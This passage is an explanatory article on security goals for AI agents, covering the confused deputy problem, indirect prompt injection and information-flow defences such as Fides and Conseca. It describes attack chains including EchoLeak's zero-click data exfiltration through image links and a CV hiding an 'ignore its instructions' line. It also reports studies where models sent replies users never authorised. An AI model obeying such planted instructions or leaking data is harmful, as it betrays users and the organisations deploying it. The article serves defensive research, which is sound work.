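# Security goals for LLM agents beyond confidentiality, integrity and availability

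## The three classic security goals and an agent that obeys the wrong instruction

Information security is the practice of protecting information, and the computer systems that hold it, from misuse. Practitioners have long divided its purpose into three goals, called the CIA triad after their initials. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not see it, integrity means keeping it correct, and availability means keeping it accessible to those who need it.

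AI agents, which are language models that work toward a task by calling software tools, don't fit this scheme well. An agent can obey an instruction from the wrong person while using only permissions that its owner rightly gave it. Researchers disagree about what kind of failure that is. Some count it as a loss of integrity, and some want to add a fourth goal to the triad. Others define the goal as faithfulness to someone's intent. Still others doubt that anyone can secure an agent's obedience and would rather limit what the agent can do.

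### What the three goals cover

US federal law defines all three goals in title 44, section 3552 of the U.S. Code, which Congress added in 2014. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". It includes authenticity and nonrepudiation, the assurance that people cannot later deny what they sent or signed. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", and availability means "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information".

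The three definitions concern who may access information, who may change it and who can rely on it being available. None of them addresses what a system does on someone's behalf or whose instructions it follows.

The text around the definitions is a little broader. The three goals protect "information and information systems" from threats including unauthorized use. In the same section, an "incident" can be a threat to these goals, but it can also be a violation of security policies or acceptable use policies. So an event can count as a security incident in US law even if no information leaks, changes or becomes unreachable. The scope of the definitions also depends heavily on the words "improper" and "unauthorized", which the section does not define.

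### How text reaches an agent

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) describes an agent as a hybrid of a language model and ordinary software. The model makes the plan, and a memory stores knowledge and a record of earlier steps. Retrieval tools collect information, for instance by searching or reading a file, while execution tools make changes by writing files, sending emails or running commands. To update a file, the agent calls one tool to read it, composes the new content, then calls another tool to save it.

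The model only produces text. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model outputs a structured request, program code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then reads the result and chooses the next step.

Four kinds of text enter this loop:

- the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from whoever built or deployed the agent;
- the user's request;
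- tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does and how to call it, and which often come from a third party;
- retrieved content, meaning whatever the agent reads while it works, such as emails, web pages, files and the results of tool calls.

The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's questions and the results of function calls through the same channel. OpenAI (2025) published the exact format that its gpt-oss models read, with an example about the weather. The example is one long string that opens with a message about the model's identity and the date. The developer's message (what most people mean by the system prompt) comes next, asking for a friendly tone and describing three functions. The user's question about the weather in San Francisco follows, then the model's reasoning, its request to a weather function, and the function's result, which is sunny and 20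 degrees. Software turns this string into a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that a model processes.

Special markers separate the pieces and give each one a role. OpenAI also ranks the roles for when instructions conflict, with the system message at the top and tool output at the bottom. But the markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model itself has to apply the ranking.

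A tool description in the model's input is hard to classify as either an order or mere information. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's API builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt. The published template puts the tool definitions before the developer's text, so a sentence by an outside tool maker can appear a few lines above the rules of the company that deployed the agent. Developers also want the model to act on these descriptions. Anthropic advises them to describe when the model should and should not use a tool, and calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work.

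### Permission to act and a reason to act

An agent's authority is what its permissions and credentials allow it to do, no matter who prompts it. If an assistant may send mail from an employee's account, it has the authority to send any message that the account could send. The mail server checks that the account may send mail, but not why the message is being sent or who wanted it sent. Whether there was a good reason for an action depends on things that the permission does not record, above all who wanted it done.

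Programs had this problem long before language models. The standard example is *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler belonged to Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run it and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory. To allow this, the staff gave it a licence to write to files in that directory.

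Tymshare's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for its debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had a licence to write there and let it overwrite the billing records, so the company lost them.

Every part of the system had followed its rules. Hardy considered the possible repairs and found most of them unworkable. The compiler could not refuse to write files in other directories, because customers had good uses for those. It could not refuse to write in its own directory either, since someone with legitimate access might want output there. A list of sensitive file names would have needed a new entry for each new sensitive file. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, and became wrong when the staff added the licence.

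Hardy argued that the compiler went wrong because it "serves two masters". It had some authority from the customer who ran it and some from its licence, and it could not specify which it was using when it opened a file. He called such a program a confused deputy. His remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. Customers would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and a customer without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it.

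The loss of the billing file fits the statutory wording on integrity, since the compiler's output destroyed information that it should not have touched. The error behind the loss is harder to classify, because the compiler used a valid licence but on behalf of the wrong party.

An agent is more exposed in one respect than Hardy's compiler, which the customer could influence only by supplying a file name where one was expected. An agent may read text by dozens of people during one task, and any of them can phrase a sentence as a request.

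### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content the agent will read, so that the agent obeys the attacker. According to Microsoft (2025), the model misinterprets specially crafted data as instructions, and the effects range from theft of the user's data to actions performed with the user's credentials. NIST, the US standards institute, calls the attack agent hijacking when it makes an agent take harmful actions.

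*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose software instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements and then pastes in the CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system. David C treats the model as a confused deputy that cannot be fixed, because in his view current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data.

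The attack has also worked against a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's own mail, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found the vulnerability in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' own account, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) is a later case study that reconstructs the attack.

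1. An outsider sends an email to an employee. The outsider has no account at the company and cannot put questions to Copilot. The email contains instructions, worded as if for the employee, and never mentions an AI.
2. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot searches the material that the employee is allowed to read, and retrieves the outsider's email together with internal documents.
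3. The model follows the instructions in the email. It picks out the most sensitive information in the text before it and writes this into the web address of an image, which it includes in its answer.
4. The employee's program displays the answer and loads the image automatically. The request for the image carries the information to the outsider's server. The employee has clicked on nothing.

Copilot and the employee were both allowed to open the documents. The outsider didn't steal a password or change any access rights. Getting the data out is a less clear example of misused access, because the researchers had to get past several filters that Microsoft had placed on incoming text and on links and images in answers. In that respect, EchoLeak was also a conventional exploit. Ravia compares its core to an old trick in which a program with few privileges gets a more privileged one to fetch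 things for it, which is also what happened to Hardy's deputy.

EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. Microsoft fixed Copilot in May 2025, and the researchers went public on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent with a Gmail account connected to it. Following hidden instructions, the agent searched for sensitive mail and then visited a web address that contained what it had found. Because the visit came from OpenAI's servers, the victim's own computer might show no trace of it.

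EchoLeak's place in the triad is uncertain because its official severity ratings disagree on whether obeying the email damaged integrity. The rating system grades confidentiality, integrity and availability separately. In the record that GCVE (2025) reproduces, Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality, a low impact on integrity and none on availability. The US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, with no impact on integrity. The two also disagreed on whether the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component, which accounts for part of the gap between their scores. Ravia wrote of a "complete compromise of M365 Copilot data integrity". None of the three disputed the impact on confidentiality. The record contains no reasons for the grades.

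### Five test cases

EchoLeak ended with secrets on an attacker's server, so a reader can classify it as a confidentiality failure without explaining what was wrong with the agent obeying the instruction. Simpler, hypothetical cases make it possible to change one circumstance at a time.

Suppose a company gives its staff a mail assistant. The company's system prompt defines the assistant's purpose as helping employees with company correspondence. The assistant can read the employee's mailbox and can write, send and forward messages from the employee's account to any address. In all five cases it stays within those permissions.

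1. **The summary.** An employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One email, from an outsider, contains an order to forward last month's messages from the finance department to an outside address. The agent writes the summary and also forwards the messages.

2. **The urgent requests.** The same email arrives, and the agent forwards the same messages to the same address. This time, however, the employee had asked it to go through the mailbox and carry out any urgent requests, and the email presents its request as urgent. Read literally, the employee's instruction covers the outsider's. Whether the employee would have wanted this particular request carried out is another matter. The mail server's log would look exactly as it does in the first case.

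3. **The tool maker's copy.** The company has connected a translation tool from another firm. The tool's description, which that firm wrote, contains an order to send the firm a copy of every message that the agent translates. An employee asks for a translation, and the agent mails off the copy. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Security of AI Agents*, imagined something close to this: a backup tool whose description recommends an extra copy to a hacker's address, for safety. Here the recipient is the tool's own maker, who may be a thief or may only want material for quality checks. The order also came in by the front door, because the company chose to install the tool.

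4. **The flattering offer.** An employee asks the agent to rank three suppliers' offers. One supplier's email contains no order of any kind, only warm praise of its own product and reliability. The agent ranks that offer first, although the same terms in sober wording would have come last. He and colleagues have a related example, in which an airline-booking application plants an instruction to overstate the number of layovers on competing flights. Take the instruction away and only persuasion remains, of a sort that also works on human buyers. The agent sends nothing to anyone.

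5. **The private errand.** There is no attacker. An employee who runs a photography business at weekends asks the assistant to write to twenty prospective clients, and it does. The employee is entitled to give the assistant orders and really wants these letters sent. The company is entitled to give it orders too, and had limited it to company correspondence.

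## The view that following a wrong instruction is a breach of integrity

When the mail assistant forwards the finance department's messages on an outsider's order, every message in the mailbox is unchanged. US law defines integrity in terms of the improper modification or destruction of information, so it is hard to say what has lost its integrity. One answer is that the agent has, because the attacker used text to tamper with its conduct. On this view, a system that an outsider can steer has lost its integrity even if all its data is intact. The idea is decades older than language models, and engineers have built working defences on it.

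### Integrity as keeping to a code of behaviour

An early account is MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), which Kenneth Biba wrote for the US Air Force. Biba took two dictionary senses of "integrity", an unimpaired condition and an uncompromising adherence to a code of values, and built on the second. He defined part of a computer system as having integrity if it can be "trusted to adhere to a well-defined code of ...", whether or not the code is a good one. Someone outside the system first establishes that a program works properly, and integrity then means that nobody can subvert it. *Integrity*, a set of Purdue University lecture notes on Biba's work, separates data integrity (nobody has changed the data incorrectly) from system integrity (the system behaves as expected).

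Biba counted supplying bad data as an attack on integrity. He distinguished direct sabotage, such as overwriting a program's files, from indirect sabotage, in which a program goes wrong because it uses data or code that a malicious party prepared. An indirect prompt injection is indirect sabotage. Biba wrote that to stop this kind of attack, a system must have a record at each access of where the information originally came from and what path it took. Agent researchers call this record provenance.

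His rules assign an integrity level to every program and every store of data, and no program may write to data above its own level. For reading, he considered three policies:

- Under the strict policy, a program may not read anything below its own level.
- Under the low-water-mark policy, a program may read anything, but its level then falls to the lowest level it has read: new level = min(own level, level of the data).
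- Under the ring policy, a program may read anything and keeps its level. The program itself has to check what it reads.

An unprotected mail assistant works under something like the ring policy. It reads whatever arrives, keeps all its permissions and has to judge for itself what to believe. Under the low-water-mark policy, it would lose the right to send mail from the employee's account as soon as it opened the outsider's email, so the theft in the first test case could not happen. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies Biba to agents in this second way. Reading untrusted data lowers the model's integrity, and the model may then no longer authorise a high-integrity action.

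But the assistant could not send anything else either. Biba anticipated this problem and wrote that the policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". A program could lock itself out of the data it needed to change, and the only way to recover was to restart the program.

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that work on data security had favoured the confidentiality the military wanted over the integrity businesses needed. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their proposal as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail. A well-formed transaction is a procedure that takes data from one valid state to another, and even authorised users may change the data only through such procedures. For instance, a clerk who may pay suppliers can't type a new balance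 into the ledger. The clerk enters a payment, the software records both sides of it, and a colleague approves it.

Clark and Wilson's approach fits agents well in one respect. The agents in the test cases all stay within their permissions, and Clark and Wilson did not consider permission enough to make a change proper.

### Noninterference

Noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced in 1982, is a stricter and more mathematical standard. SRI, the research institute whose computer science laboratory developed the theory, explains that one security domain does not interfere with another if nothing it does can influence the outputs the other later sees. The original concern was secrecy, so a user without clearance should see the same outputs whatever the cleared users are doing. For integrity the direction is reversed, and untrusted input must not influence trusted output.

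Let *t* stand for an agent's trusted input, such as the system prompt and the user's request, and *u* for the untrusted text that it reads. Let *A*(*t*, *u*) be the list of actions that the agent takes, in order and with all their details. The agent satisfies noninterference if

*A*(*t*, *u*) = *A*(*t*, *u′*) for every *t* and every pair *u*, *u′*.

The agent must take the same actions in the same order even if the untrusted text is replaced with any other text. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a test of this has to hold the random choices fixed or compare probabilities. *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, adapts the same idea.

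The first test case fails noninterference because the agent forwards the finance messages when the outsider's email is in the mailbox, but not when a harmless email replaces it. Applying this standard doesn't require deciding whether the email was malicious or contained an instruction, so it is also useful for the flattering offer, which contains no instruction. If ranking the suppliers counts as an action, the agent fails that case too, because the offer's warm wording changed the ranking. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) has a narrower requirement for such cases, called judgment integrity. The private errand passes if the employee's own request counts as trusted input.

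However, legitimate tasks also fail this test. A summary of the morning's mail should change when the mail changes, and an answer to a supplier's question should change with the question.

### Input, processing and output

*Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2025) makes the most sweeping recent case for the integrity view. OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, the four steps that US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe how fighter pilots make decisions. An agent repeats the same steps. Boyd's pilots could mostly trust their observations because fooling a radar required physical interference, but when an agent reads the web, its adversaries can write what it observes.

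Raghavan and Schneier conclude that agents need integrity of input, processing and output. They don't define the three separately but list risks at each step of the agent's loop. At the input, nothing authenticates what the agent observes. During processing, poisoned training data or injected text can shape how the model interprets a situation and what it decides. At the output, each tool call relies on the earlier steps having gone well. Raghavan and Schneier doubt that delimiters or a ranking of instructions can fix this, because attackers can write delimiters too and claim high priority for their own text.

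Raghavan and Schneier say that agents lack "semantic integrity", which means verifying "not just data but interpretation". An older tool such as a checksum, a short number computed from a file to reveal any alteration, would confirm that the outsider's email reached the mailbox exactly as written. It wouldn't detect that the model then took the email for an order. Raghavan and Schneier ask how anyone would checksum a thought but leave the question open, so semantic integrity doesn't yet come with a test that an engineer could run.

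Schneier repeated the argument on 25 March 2026 at RSAC, a security conference in San Francisco. According to SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026), he called integrity the neglected goal of the triad and counted prompt injection as an integrity attack, along with stickers on road signs that fool self-driving cars. He revived an obsolete adjective, "integrous", for systems that have integrity. His recommendations for building them included authenticating sources, granting as few privileges as possible and strictly separating content from commands.

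Schneier's concept of integrity is very broad. One of his examples is the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed Windows machines around the world with no attacker involved. If integrity covers every way in which a system can be incorrect, prompt injection is a breach of it, but so is an arithmetic error, and the term doesn't distinguish obeying the wrong person from other failures. Proponents of the integrity view can avoid this problem by naming the failure more precisely while keeping to the three goals. Kim and colleagues do this in their survey, which lists "wrong instruction following" as one of seven kinds of risk spanning the three goals. They define it as following an attacker's injected prompts instead of the instructions that users or developers intended.

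### Labels in a working agent

Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, implement a version of the older security models. Both rely on the Dual LLM pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one LLM plans the work and calls the tools, while a second, quarantined LLM reads untrusted text but has no tools.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, as a code-based planner that borrows from the Dual LLM pattern. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* adds that it uses capabilities and a deterministic interpreter. Capabilities are tags on the data that limit what the program may do with it. The planning model writes its plan as a program, and ordinary software executes it. If the employee asks for a summary of the morning's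 mail, the program fetches the mail, passes it to the quarantined model and displays the result. Because the plan is written before the mail is fetched, the outsider's email cannot add a step that forwards anything.

Costa and colleagues built Fides at Microsoft. It uses information-flow control, which means it labels data by source and secrecy and blocks flows that the labels forbid. A user might, for example, ask it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack.

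1. **Labelling.** Fides treats the system prompt and the user's request as trusted. The emails come back from the mail tool with an "untrusted" label and a list of the people who may read them.
2. **Spreading.** Anything made from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. One untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted. If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one document and Bo, Cy and Di another, only Bo and Cy may read a text that draws on both. A model's answer inherits the labels of everything in its input, since the system can't trace precisely which parts influenced the answer.
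3. **Hiding.** If the planning model saw the emails, its whole conversation would become untrusted. Fides therefore stores them in variables and shows the model only the variables' names.
4. **Reading in quarantine.** The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise what the variables hold. The summary goes into another variable, again with the label "untrusted".
5. **Checking.** The planning model requests a Slack message with the summary as its text. Ordinary code now applies two rules. The decision to send and the choice of recipient must come from a trusted context, and everyone who receives the message must have the right to read its contents. The user's request alone determined the recipient, so the message can go out if the colleague may read the emails.

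If one of the emails contained a hidden order to forward messages, only the quarantined model would read it, and that model cannot forward anything. If the planning model opened the emails itself, its conversation would become untrusted and Fides would refuse its next request to send a message. Fides follows Biba's low-water-mark policy but adds variables so that the conversation's integrity level drops less often.

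The attack can still work on the quarantined model. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make it produce an empty summary, and a supplier's flattery could presumably also slant one. A stricter rule that also required the message text to be trusted would prevent this, but the agent could then never send a summary of outside mail.

Fides has a different gap in the case of the tool maker's copy, because Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Fides would therefore treat the translation firm's instruction to copy the message as part of the agent's own configuration. Only its rule about who may read data could stop the copy, and only if the firm had no right to see the message.

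Fides also does not enforce full noninterference. It blocks direct flows of data, but someone who can see which tools the agent calls may still learn a little from the sequence. Costa and colleagues judged full noninterference too restrictive because it would leave an agent that had read anything secret with hardly any usable tools that have publicly visible effects.

### What the labels stop and what they cost

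Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacker goals. They paired each task with every attacker goal in the same environment and used an attack that assumes the attacker knows the agent's tools. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and averaged the figures over five runs.

An ordinary agent without label checks carried out 152 of the injected attacks. Fides with its checks switched off, so that it only hid untrusted text, carried out 21. A simpler defence, which asks the model at the start to discard the tools it won't need, let through 20. No attack succeeded against Fides with its checks on, or against an ordinary agent with the same kind of checks.

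The finding of zero successful attacks depends on two choices. AgentDojo has no labels, so the researchers marked as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. A company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. The researchers also reviewed the successes that AgentDojo had recorded and removed those they considered misjudged. Some were calls that the checks had blocked. Others were attacks that altered a text without changing the agent's course of action or leaking anything, which is close to what happens in the flattering offer. The result is therefore strong evidence that labels stop hijacked actions, but much weaker evidence that they prevent corrupted advice.

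The checks also cost a great deal of useful work, even when nobody attacked:

| Tasks completed by GPT-4o, no attack | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Across the four environments, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84 per cent of its tasks without checks and 42 per cent with them. Fides recovered some of that loss, completing 50 per cent. With o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, Fides's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16, and its score on the travel tasks rose from 41 to 68 per cent.

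OpenAI released both models in 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to what Fides would achieve with a current model. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o mixing up variable names and making unnecessary calls, which better models should do less often. Another part came from Fides's rules. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the agent has read the file, its context is untrusted, and Fides blocks the payment however capable the model is. Costa and colleagues say that most of the failures they examined were intended blocks of this kind.

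### Following a recipe

The main objection to the integrity view, which the banking tasks illustrate, is that people often want an agent to act on what a stranger wrote. A user may give it a recipe from a website and tell it to order the ingredients, or ask it to pay a bill. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, grants that a useful agent violates the classical integrity requirement by design, because it pays the amount on an invoice that an attacker may have written. If honest shopping and the theft of the finance messages both breach integrity, then the breach can't be what makes the theft wrong.

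The classic reply is that influence from untrusted data breaches integrity only if nobody has endorsed it. Endorsement is a deliberate decision to treat certain untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. The user who hands over the recipe endorses its list of ingredients as a shopping list, but not an instruction at the bottom of the page to send the user's address to the website.

Fides can limit how much untrusted information it endorses. Suppose a user asks it to look through three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The next step depends on what strangers wrote, so the planning model has to learn something from the emails. Fides lets it ask the quarantined model a question and restricts the answer to yes or no. An attacker can influence that answer but can't fit a new instruction into it, and the policy may allow actions based on it. The quarantined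 model then extracts the date and participants into a variable, which goes to the calendar tool. An outsider can probably still add a bogus meeting to the calendar, but can't turn the task into a payment. Costa and colleagues left the restricted answers out of their AgentDojo test because most of its tasks did not need them, so the scores don't measure how well this works.

The quarantined model can choose from a short list of actions instead of answering yes or no. One of Costa and colleagues' examples offers three options: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward an email. In the second test case, the employee told the assistant to carry out any urgent requests. If the list includes forwarding, the outsider's email can cause the model to choose it. If it doesn't, the assistant also won't act on a colleague's urgent request for a document. The labels enforce whichever list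 someone has written, but they can't be used to determine how much the employee meant to delegate.

An endorsement also gives little assurance if the attacker can trigger it. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might promote a document from untrusted to trusted after a commercial detector has found no injection in it, and they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. The attacker writes the text the detector examines, and can keep rewriting it until it passes. *Non-malleability* requires that someone who controls only low-integrity data must not be able to cause its promotion. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) builds this into an agent's memory with a rule that goes back to Clark and Wilson's separation of duties. Information from outside starts with no authority to direct actions, and gains it only if at least two independent parties vouch for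 it.

That leaves the labour of writing endorsements. In a conventional program, the programmer can mark the exceptions in the code. Dongol points out that a model chooses an agent's behaviour anew for each task, so somebody would have to write endorsements for each task as well. His alternative, relative integrity, compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same checks. The reference reads untrusted text as data but never obeys it. Leaving some technicalities aside, if untrusted text makes any difference to what the real agent does, then for every such text *u* there must be some text *u′* with

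*A*(*t*, *u*) = *R*(*t*, *u′*),

where *R* gives the actions of the reference agent. An attacker may influence the agent, in other words, but only in ways in which an attacker could also influence an agent that takes no orders from strangers.

Dongol illustrates the definition with a request to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice has an added line ordering a further £1,000 payment to Mallory, the agent breaches relative integrity by obeying it, because no invoice could make the reference agent pay twice. The agent also breaches relative integrity if it obeys an order to delete Bob's email afterwards. But it does not if it obeys an order to change the payee to Mallory, because the reference agent would have paid Mallory if her name had been in the payee field.

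The last verdict is hard to accept at first, because Mallory gets the money either way. Dongol answers that the weakness is in the plan, which accepts any payee named on an invoice, and should be fixed there. By the same reasoning, the first test case is a breach, since a plan for summarising mail doesn't include forwarding it. The urgent requests are harder to judge, because if the plan is to carry out any request in an urgent email, an agent that follows it already lets outsiders choose its actions, and the theft would probably not breach relative integrity.

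Dongol also applies the definition to EchoLeak and finds that relative integrity held, because Copilot leaked the data through a kind of image that it normally put in its answers. Only the corresponding standard for confidentiality failed. This is surprising because Ravia had called EchoLeak a complete compromise of data integrity.

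## The view that agents need a fourth goal, contextual security

Whether the outsider's urgent request breaches relative integrity depends on the plan the agent is following, so someone first has to decide what the employee's task allows. In a March 2026 survey, Kim and colleagues treat that decision as a fourth security goal, called contextual security, alongside confidentiality, integrity and availability.

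### What the definition covers

An agent's context is all the input the model has when it chooses its next step. Kim and colleagues give system prompts, user goals, tool descriptions and retrieved snippets as examples of its elements. Contextual security requires the context to stay aligned with the task the user intended. It governs which elements are admissible and which take priority over others.

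They want the goal to prevent instruction override, context drift and unsafe tool selection, but don't define these terms. Instruction override presumably covers the first test case, in which the agent follows an instruction in an outsider's email. Context drift sounds like a slower failure, in which accumulated material distracts the agent from its task. An agent selects a tool unsafely if, for example, it forwards messages when its job is to summarise them.

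Kim and colleagues require a ranking of the elements but don't supply one. A translation tool's description and an employee's request are both on their list, so the definition alone doesn't determine whether the tool maker may ask for a copy. In the private errand example, the user's intended task favours the employee, but the company's system prompt is also an element and might outrank the employee's wishes. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) goes further by dividing contextual security into four properties.

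The word "admissible" is also ambiguous, because the definition uses it both for content the agent may read and for content it may take orders from. The agent has to read the outsider's email to summarise it, but it shouldn't follow any orders in the email.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) extends the triad differently, adding safety, privacy, fairness, accountability and "agency control", which means that a model cannot exceed the user's intent, its tools' privileges or the organisation's policy. The private errand violates agency control because the company's policy excludes it, even though the employee wants it. Kim and colleagues' wording does not clearly settle this case. Kim and colleagues also count wrong instruction following among the risks that integrity addresses, so contextual security overlaps with integrity.

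### The origin in contextual integrity

Kim and colleagues trace their goal to contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. Many accounts of privacy concentrate on restricting access to certain kinds of information. For Nissenbaum, what matters is whether information flows appropriately. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, break the theory down into four claims:

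- Privacy is the appropriate flow of information.
- A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its social setting, such as medicine or education.
- A full description of a flow has five parameters, and the analysis is inconclusive if any of them is missing.
- A flow that breaks a norm may still be legitimate. To judge it, one considers who gains and who loses, what happens to values such as fairness, and whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting.

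To illustrate the five parameters, they describe a patient who gives a doctor medical data for a check-up. Most people would object if the doctor passed the same data to the patient's employer.

Nissenbaum's theory applies to flows of information, but agents also take actions. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) extends the theory by treating an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects. The last parameter, the transmission principle, then becomes the authority for the action, meaning what the user has delegated. The table applies this version to the first test case.

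| Parameter | Visit to the doctor | The summary |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient | The outsider who wrote the email |
| Recipient | The doctor | The outside address |
| Subject | The patient | The finance department |
| Type of information | Medical data | Last month's messages, to be forwarded |
| Transmission principle | For a medical check-up | The employee asked only for a summary |

For the urgent requests, only the last row would change, because the employee told the agent to carry out any urgent requests. The theory shows clearly where the two cases differ, but it can't determine how broadly the employee meant that instruction.

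Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested whether models' actions depend on what the user has delegated, using 4,200 pairs of business emails and an assistant that could send replies. In half the trials the user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, sent a reply in about half of these trials. A version with extra training against prompt injection replied in more than 85 per cent of them. The emails contained none of the usual wording of an attack, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, which may be why the training didn't help. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost never replied without permission until an attacker rewrote the emails to include forged consent from the user.

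The link to Nissenbaum's theory is looser than the name suggests. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu examined nine works that applied contextual integrity to language models. Seven used all five of the theory's parameters, but only one kept to its definition of privacy. The standard in all nine was a substitute for actual social norms, such as statutes, surveys or the user's instructions, and none mentioned the procedure for judging whether a norm is legitimate. One of the nine was AirGapAgent, an earlier system that Bagdasarian helped to build. It limits an agent to information relevant to its task, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu classify as data minimisation.

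Kim and colleagues acknowledge this criticism. The nine works are about privacy, so the criticism doesn't apply directly to contextual security, but it does draw attention to how far the new goal departs from Nissenbaum's theory. In that theory, norms serve a collective good and can override what an individual wants. US doctors, for instance, have to report certain diseases even if their patients don't want them to. Contextual security measures an agent's actions against its user's intent, so the employee's wish to send private letters carries much more weight than it would under Nissenbaum's theory. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu don't object to researchers borrowing parts of the theory, as long as the researchers don't claim to have applied all of it.

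### A policy for every task

Kim and colleagues cite two systems as sources for their goal. One is Conseca, which Tsai and Bagdasarian built at Google for an agent that operates a Linux computer and describe in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025). They point out that deleting an email can be right or wrong depending on its contents, why the user wants it deleted and whether the account is for work. Nobody can write fixed rules in advance for every such situation, so Conseca has a language model write a new policy for each task.

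1. The user gives the agent a task. The policy model receives the task, the tools' documentation and any other context that the developer has chosen to trust. In the prototype, this includes the date and time, usernames, email addresses, mail categories, and the names of files and folders. The model doesn't see the contents of emails or files.
2. The model writes the policy. For each function, it records whether the agent may call it, what the arguments must look like and, in plain English, why.
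3. A separate model, the planner, works on the task. It can read emails and files freely, and it proposes one command at a time.
4. Ordinary code compares each command with the policy. If the command fits, the agent runs it. Otherwise the planner gets the recorded reason for the refusal and can try something else.

The last step doesn't use a language model, so text in an email can't make it reverse a refusal. CaMeL and Fides keep untrusted text away from the model that plans, whereas Conseca keeps it away from the model that writes the rules. Conseca's planner keeps its full view of the task, and developers have to change less in an existing agent.

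Tsai and Bagdasarian give part of the policy for a user, Alice, who asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The agent may send email, but only from Alice, only to an address at work.com and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It may not delete email, since the task doesn't require it. If an email contained an instruction to send the finance department's messages to an outside address, the code would reject the command because of the recipient.

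The policy fits the task only roughly. The code would refuse a reply with the subject "Server down", however urgent the matter, but it would accept any text in the body of a message. The constraints are regular expressions, patterns that code matches against text, and are easy to get slightly wrong. The published pattern for the recipient doesn't require the address to end in work.com, so an address at work.com.example.net, which belongs to somebody else, would pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a simpler constraint language would avoid the complexity of regular expressions.

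### What the Conseca test measured

Tsai and Bagdasarian set up a computer with ten users, each with files and a mailbox, and wrote 20 tasks that required several steps and some judgement. One task was to remove duplicate files and email a report of how many there were. They ran the tasks five times under each of four policies, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Inappropriate actions denied? |
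|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Permissive (everything except deletion) | 12.2 | No |
| Restrictive (nothing that changes data) | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

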